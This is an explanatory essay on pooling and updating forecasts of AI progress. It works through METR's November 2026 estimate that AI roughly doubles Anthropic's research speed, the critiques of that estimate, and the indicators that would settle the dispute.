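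The choice of method matters much less for most forecasts of AI progress, because they are closer together. METR's 20% and 8% combine to 14% or 13%, depending on the method. The two invented forecasters in the section on priors gave AGI by 2036 a 12% and a 41% chance, and their forecasts combine to 26% or 24%.

### People who read the same sources

Both rules assume that the forecasters mostly share their evidence. If they don't, the right answer can be more extreme than any individual forecast. Suppose two people start at 50% and each reaches 80% from completely separate evidence. Each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplying the ratios gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both reached 80% by reading the same METR report, the answer is still 80%.

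Most people who forecast AI are closer to the second case. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasters count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters count as 1.8, and a thousand still count as fewer than two. For the same reason, ten skeptics who cite the same few essays count as fewer than ten independent forecasters.

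A reader should therefore combine people within each school of thought before combining the schools. Otherwise, the side that publishes more forecasts gets more weight. The split among the 22 participants doesn't show how common either view is, because the institute recruited 11 from each side. The participants also relied heavily on people who shared their view. For each group, the most informative question was whether those people would change their minds.

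### AI forecasting systems as advisers

According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. The best are specialized systems from start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A reader can use these systems to get a cheap second opinion on an election, a law or a company's revenue.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives reasons for caution about this leading test of AI forecasters. The human baseline comes from a single round in 2024, many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sports, and so many systems are tested so often that there is a good chance at least one will pass by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. These objections date from early 2026, when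 superforecasters still led the ranking, and they come from a company that competes with AI forecasters. They weaken the claim that AI forecasts better than the best humans more than they weaken the claim that it is useful.

The harder questions in this debate are conditional, such as how likely rapid economic growth would be if AI automated research. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Specialists think the systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show that one thing causes the other. Growth might be higher in worlds with automated research because those worlds also have more investment. The institute is using a strategy game to test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, since researchers can reload a saved position,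 change one thing and see what happens.

Readers can check for themselves whether a forecasting system's probabilities are consistent. Suppose it puts the chance of rapid growth at 20% overall, 30% if AI automates research and 10% if it doesn't, and the chance that AI automates research at 80%. The last three figures imply an overall chance of 0.8 × 30% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 26%, rather than 20%, so at least one of the four is wrong. Inconsistency is a good reason not to use the answers, though consistent answers can still be inaccurate.

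AI systems have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Telling a system to assume that the fast-progress view is correct doesn't fix this. Specialists told Astral Codex Ten that the system just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. Nobody has shown that these systems can forecast decades ahead. Systems that learned from the same text and search the same news probably share many errors, so it makes sense to treat their agreement as one adviser's opinion.

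### Probability and the cost of being wrong

The harm a mistake would cause should affect what people do about a forecast, not how probable they think the event is. One of the institute's skeptics wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% can agree about the policy without raising their estimate.

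A precaution that would certainly prevent a catastrophe is worth taking, on average, if the probability of the catastrophe is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents. If the precaution costs a thousandth of the harm, the threshold is 0.1%, and both groups should take it, though the skeptics' estimate is only just high enough. If it costs a twentieth, the threshold is 5%, so the concerned group should still take it but the skeptics should refuse. For a reader in between, the decision then depends on the pooling rule, because a pooled estimate of 10% is above the threshold and one of 1.7% is below it.

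Someone who raises their estimate from 0.12% to 5% because extinction would be terrible counts the harm twice, once in the probability and again in the decision. A government that lowers its estimate because the precaution is expensive counts the cost twice in the same way.

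## A worked case: the November 2026 report on faster research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) into 2027, while critics replied that METR's report supports much less than that. The dispute is a good exercise because one side had published its expectations in advance, so a reader can calculate how much the report should have surprised that side. The exercise is harder because outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

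### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, interviewing around fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment for the work.

The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that also covers unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in 23.

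The interval depends on METR's choice of method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

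Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A single jump and a lasting speed-up lead to very different forecasts, and the evidence for telling them apart comes largely from models that outsiders can't test.

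METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted. But a year is short enough that several such causes, one after another, could have sustained it.

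Staff who use the best internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive. The figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack, and METR finds such reports hard to interpret. Even if the figure is accurate, a twelvefold increase in researchers' output could have only doubled progress, because experiments still need computer chips and time to run.

If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Lifland and colleagues also use 1.7. Applying the same 80% to the 1.4-fold figure for all developers gives only 1.3.

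### How much was already public

Mowshowitz says the report changed his mind only slightly. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document Anthropic publishes with a new model) had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and a later card for a Haiku model had put it at about 1.7. He was surprised that METR was surprised, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

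Anthropic had also published a risk report in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

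The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic has promised to take certain precautions by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A few days before METR published its review, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing personally, quotes the filing.

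An earlier hint came in July, when Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. But if twelve times the output gives only twice the progress, as the staff reports imply, then twice the output gives only about 1.2 times the progress. So someone who accepted Kwa's estimate in July could still have been surprised by the figure of 1.7 in November.

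So Mowshowitz is right about the test scores, which had already shown most of the acceleration by the end of October. But the system-card figures he cites were for the total speed-up and did not show how much of it came from AI. METR added an outsider's estimate of AI's share, a check on training compute and the latest internal models.

### How far to move from 4%

The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress gave probabilities for this kind of result. In August, even the most aggressive version, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. A probability of 4% is odds of 1 to 24. By Bayes's rule, a report with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises that probability to 17%, a ratio of 20 raises it to 45%, and a ratio of 24 raises it to 50%.

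We can roughly estimate the right ratio from METR's own uncertainty. The ratio is how many times more likely METR's estimate would be if the true speed-up were about 2 than if it were 1.3, assuming errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Using the published confidence interval for the benchmark scores, the ratio is about 17. Using METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, it is about 8 if that range should contain the truth 95% of the time, and only 2.4 if it should do so 80% of the time. The ratio for the claim about AI should be somewhat lower, because these figures are for the total speed-up and AI's share of it is a further guess.

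METR's initial skepticism is a reason to raise the estimate. METR explains in its report (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. The evidence must have been stronger than METR's wide range alone suggests to move doubtful people to an estimate of 2. The range already includes their doubt, so a reader who discounts the report again because acceleration is implausible counts the same doubt twice.

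Anthropic's redactions are hardly evidence either way on whether its research has sped up. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would be commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. A company that had sped up its research would want to hide how, but it would also keep its training data and internal figures secret if there had been no speed-up.

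The redactions limit how strong the report can be as evidence for outsiders, who can't check it for mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that METR misread the evidence in a way that would have led it to the same conclusion whether or not the speed-up was real. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 10, no matter how convincing the hidden evidence looked. A 5% chance would allow a ratio of up to 20, but 5% seems optimistic for this report. METR says that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and that some of its staff still disagree about the conclusions. Two Anthropic researchers also collected data and did analysis for the project.

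*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses the report alongside Anthropic's stock-market listing that month, for which the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may well pay more for a company whose product improves itself. But Anthropic had a reason to report a low figure too, since reaching a factor of 2 brings obligations, and its August report did err on the low side. METR has no shares to sell and could publish its main conclusions without Anthropic's approval. The listing is a reason to look harder at which data Anthropic supplied, but not to ignore the result.

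A ratio between 5 and 10 therefore seems reasonable, which moves 4% to somewhere between 17% and 29%. Someone who had followed the system cards would have started higher, at 11% before METR published if the cards warranted a ratio of 3. For that person, the report should get a smaller ratio, because it relies on much of the same AECI data. A ratio of 4 gives 33%. Multiplying the 3 by 10 would give 56%, but that would count the same test scores twice.

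A probability for the speed-up isn't yet a probability for SAR. In this invented example, a reader gives SAR by the end of 2027 a 40% chance if AI is making progress at least 1.7 times as fast, and 8% if it isn't:

| Chance that the speed-up from AI is at least 1.7 | Chance of SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 4% (August) | 9% |
| 17% (ratio of 5) | 13% |
| 33% (system cards and METR) | 19% |
| 100% | 40% |

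Even a reader who fully believed METR would go no higher than 40%. To call SAR "likely" in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues do, a reader has to accept the speed-up and also think it will probably lead to a superhuman researcher within about a year. That last claim is a forecast, which METR's data can support only indirectly.

### Repairing a surprised model

Lifland and colleagues took the 1.7 as given and asked what it implied. In one of their methods, *filtering*, they ran the existing model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that showed a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those runs is February 2027.

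Filtering is a proper Bayesian update if one of the model's runs is roughly right. But when a model gave less than 4% to what happened, all of its runs may share a flaw. Suppose a forecaster had 90% trust in the model, put 10% on it missing something important, and thought such a speed-up had a 20% chance in that second case. If the speed-up is real, trust in the model should fall to 64%, and the probability that it is missing something important should rise to 36%. More than a third of the forecast should then come from somewhere other than the filtered runs.

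In the median case, the surviving runs also give AI in September 2026 the research taste (judgement about experiments) of a median human researcher. Yet in METR's November tests, none of the evaluations that AI models designed were useful, and people at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting humans rather than by working alone. Neither finding measures research taste directly, but both suggest that the runs reach the right speed-up for the wrong reason. If AI's judgement is worse than in the runs and something else is producing the speed-up, February 2027 is too early.

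The forecasters tried a second filter, which also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that passed the first filter. The forecast is still fragile, since one extra data point moved it noticeably.

Their other methods replace the model with simple trends. A straight-line extension of research taste at the recent pace of progress gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty, and an extension of staff's own reports about productivity gives mid-2028. Simple trends avoid errors about mechanisms by leaving them out, so they give no sign that a mechanism is about to stop working. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that these undermine their main conclusions.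 They also couldn't settle on why the model had failed. Until someone explains the failure, it makes sense to widen the range of dates as well as move it earlier.

### Tasks that last minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam thinks the forecasters are extending the wrong trend. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures from January to July for how often AI completed internal tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for one period, and OpenAI extended its series in November. At 80% reliability, AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools.

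The usual conversion from ECI scores gives time horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, or roughly nine hours and six hours. If experts' greater speed accounts for a full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap remains, presumably because real work is messier than a benchmark.

At one doubling every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would put real work about 20 months behind the benchmarks. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and that between June and October OpenAI's internal task length rose far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. This is his strongest evidence. However, researchers may give AI harder work as it improves. A sixteen-minute task in October might then be more difficult than one in June, and the figures would understate progress.

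However, METR's estimate is consistent with AI that can only be trusted with short tasks. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the day on tasks of about 16 minutes. AI does each one correctly 80% of the time, and it takes three minutes to give the instructions and check the answer. When the AI fails, the researcher does the work by hand. The average task then takes 3 + 0.2 × 16 minutes, or 6.2 minutes instead of 16. The day's work takes 63% as long, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as productive, even though the AI can't be trusted with anything that takes an hour.

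This example doesn't reach METR's figure, since a 1.6-fold gain in people's output speeds up progress by less than that. To reach it, AI would also have to run many experiments at once, or help most with whatever is holding research back. But the example shows how AI can speed up research even if it completes only short tasks reliably. That limit counts against a forecast that AI will soon work without researchers, though it doesn't show how much AI helps them now.

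OpenAI has similar tools but found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, which is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate. Anthropic may use AI better or have better internal models, OpenAI's measure may be less sensitive, or part of Anthropic's acceleration may have nothing to do with AI. Naam says much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, and METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Naam also calls it irresponsible that Anthropic has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

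### What the extra progress cost

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano accept that AI progress has accelerated but focus on its cost. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, their work shows that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam says they attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, but leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Hyperdimensional reports related doubts from two skeptics writing in a personal capacity, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Critics of the report say that it lacks empirical rigor and that spending on compute is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

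This can be true even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, because a laboratory also spends money on experiments, data, staff and the chips that run AI agents. When Anthropic spends more to have Claude test a thousand ideas, an economist counts the spending as a larger input, and METR counts the work as AI doing research. The two accounts conflict only if the extra spending would have produced most of the acceleration without AI doing the research, because AI's share would then be well below 80%.

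The price matters most for what happens next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models the process as a set of feedback loops whose strengths multiply. In a simple version with one loop, better AI raises research output, which produces better AI. If a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, the total approaches 2% and the process fades out. If each 1% leads to more than another 1%, the process keeps accelerating by itself. Wu estimates from existing data that the loops are still too weak for this but are getting stronger. Even if METR's speed-up is entirely real, progress in the first case would return to a slower pace if investors stopped paying for ever larger inputs.

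METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in that assessment. Progress could still be getting more expensive, since the cost may not be a bottleneck for a company that can raise enough money. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

The economist Robin Hanson lists other explanations in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, including a one-time jump and a shift of compute toward reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He also doubts that gains in mathematics and coding will carry over to most jobs. METR doesn't dispute this, since it limited its estimate to well-specified tasks. But Hanson's doubt conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh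 Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, takes the opposite view from Hanson about AI research. He thinks it resembles mathematics, where persistence and a vast number of attempts pay off, so AI could go from useless to excellent at it just as suddenly, though readers can't infer much about hospitals or law firms from either man's argument.

### Results due by mid-2027

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its threshold. An announcement that Anthropic has crossed the threshold would be weak new evidence, because the stock-market filing already contained a warning about this. A table of scores for Anthropic's older models, retested in the same way as the new ones, would be more useful, because it could show whether the 1.9 comes partly from early scores that were too low.

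Other companies' statements since October add little evidence. According to therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, *2027*, OpenAI rated a new Astra model High for AI self-improvement in a 17 November system card, and Google's chief executive told investors in October that he expected AI to speed up development further over the next year. But OpenAI sets its own rating scale, and an executive on an earnings call would probably sound optimistic whether or not a speedup was likely.

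Better evidence will come from figures that the two sides should predict differently. In the table below, the expected ECI gains assume an earlier pace of 15 points a year, and the slower growth in OpenAI's tasks assumes one doubling a year.

| What to check | If AI keeps speeding up research | If the speed-up is small or temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in outsiders' ECI scores for Anthropic's best models over six months | About 14 points | 7 or 8 points |
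| Length of OpenAI's internal tasks at 80% reliability, April 2027 | About 45 minutes | About 23 minutes |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, February 2027 | About 40% | Still close to August's 26% |
| Spending for each further ECI point | Steady or falling | Rising quickly |

The 40% comes from Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. If "leads" means more than half, a steady rise from August would reach about 40% by February. Anthropic uses its own models for these ratings, so an outside check would make this figure much more valuable.

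A reader can write down in advance how much each result would change their estimate. Someone who gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI makes Anthropic's progress at least 1.7 times as fast might think a rise of 12 ECI points or more has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false. Such a rise would raise their estimate to 63%, and a smaller one would lower it to 17%. The test works only if Anthropic releases its best models. If it holds them back for safety reasons, as its chief executive has urged the industry to consider, its public progress could look slow while its internal progress stayed fast.

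The cost figures may be the easiest to get, because Anthropic is a listed company and has to publish regular accounts, which will show what it spends on research and computing. If its spending growth slows in 2027 but its models keep improving at the new rate, Imas and Garicano's explanation will look much weaker. If progress slows too, METR's 80% will need revising.
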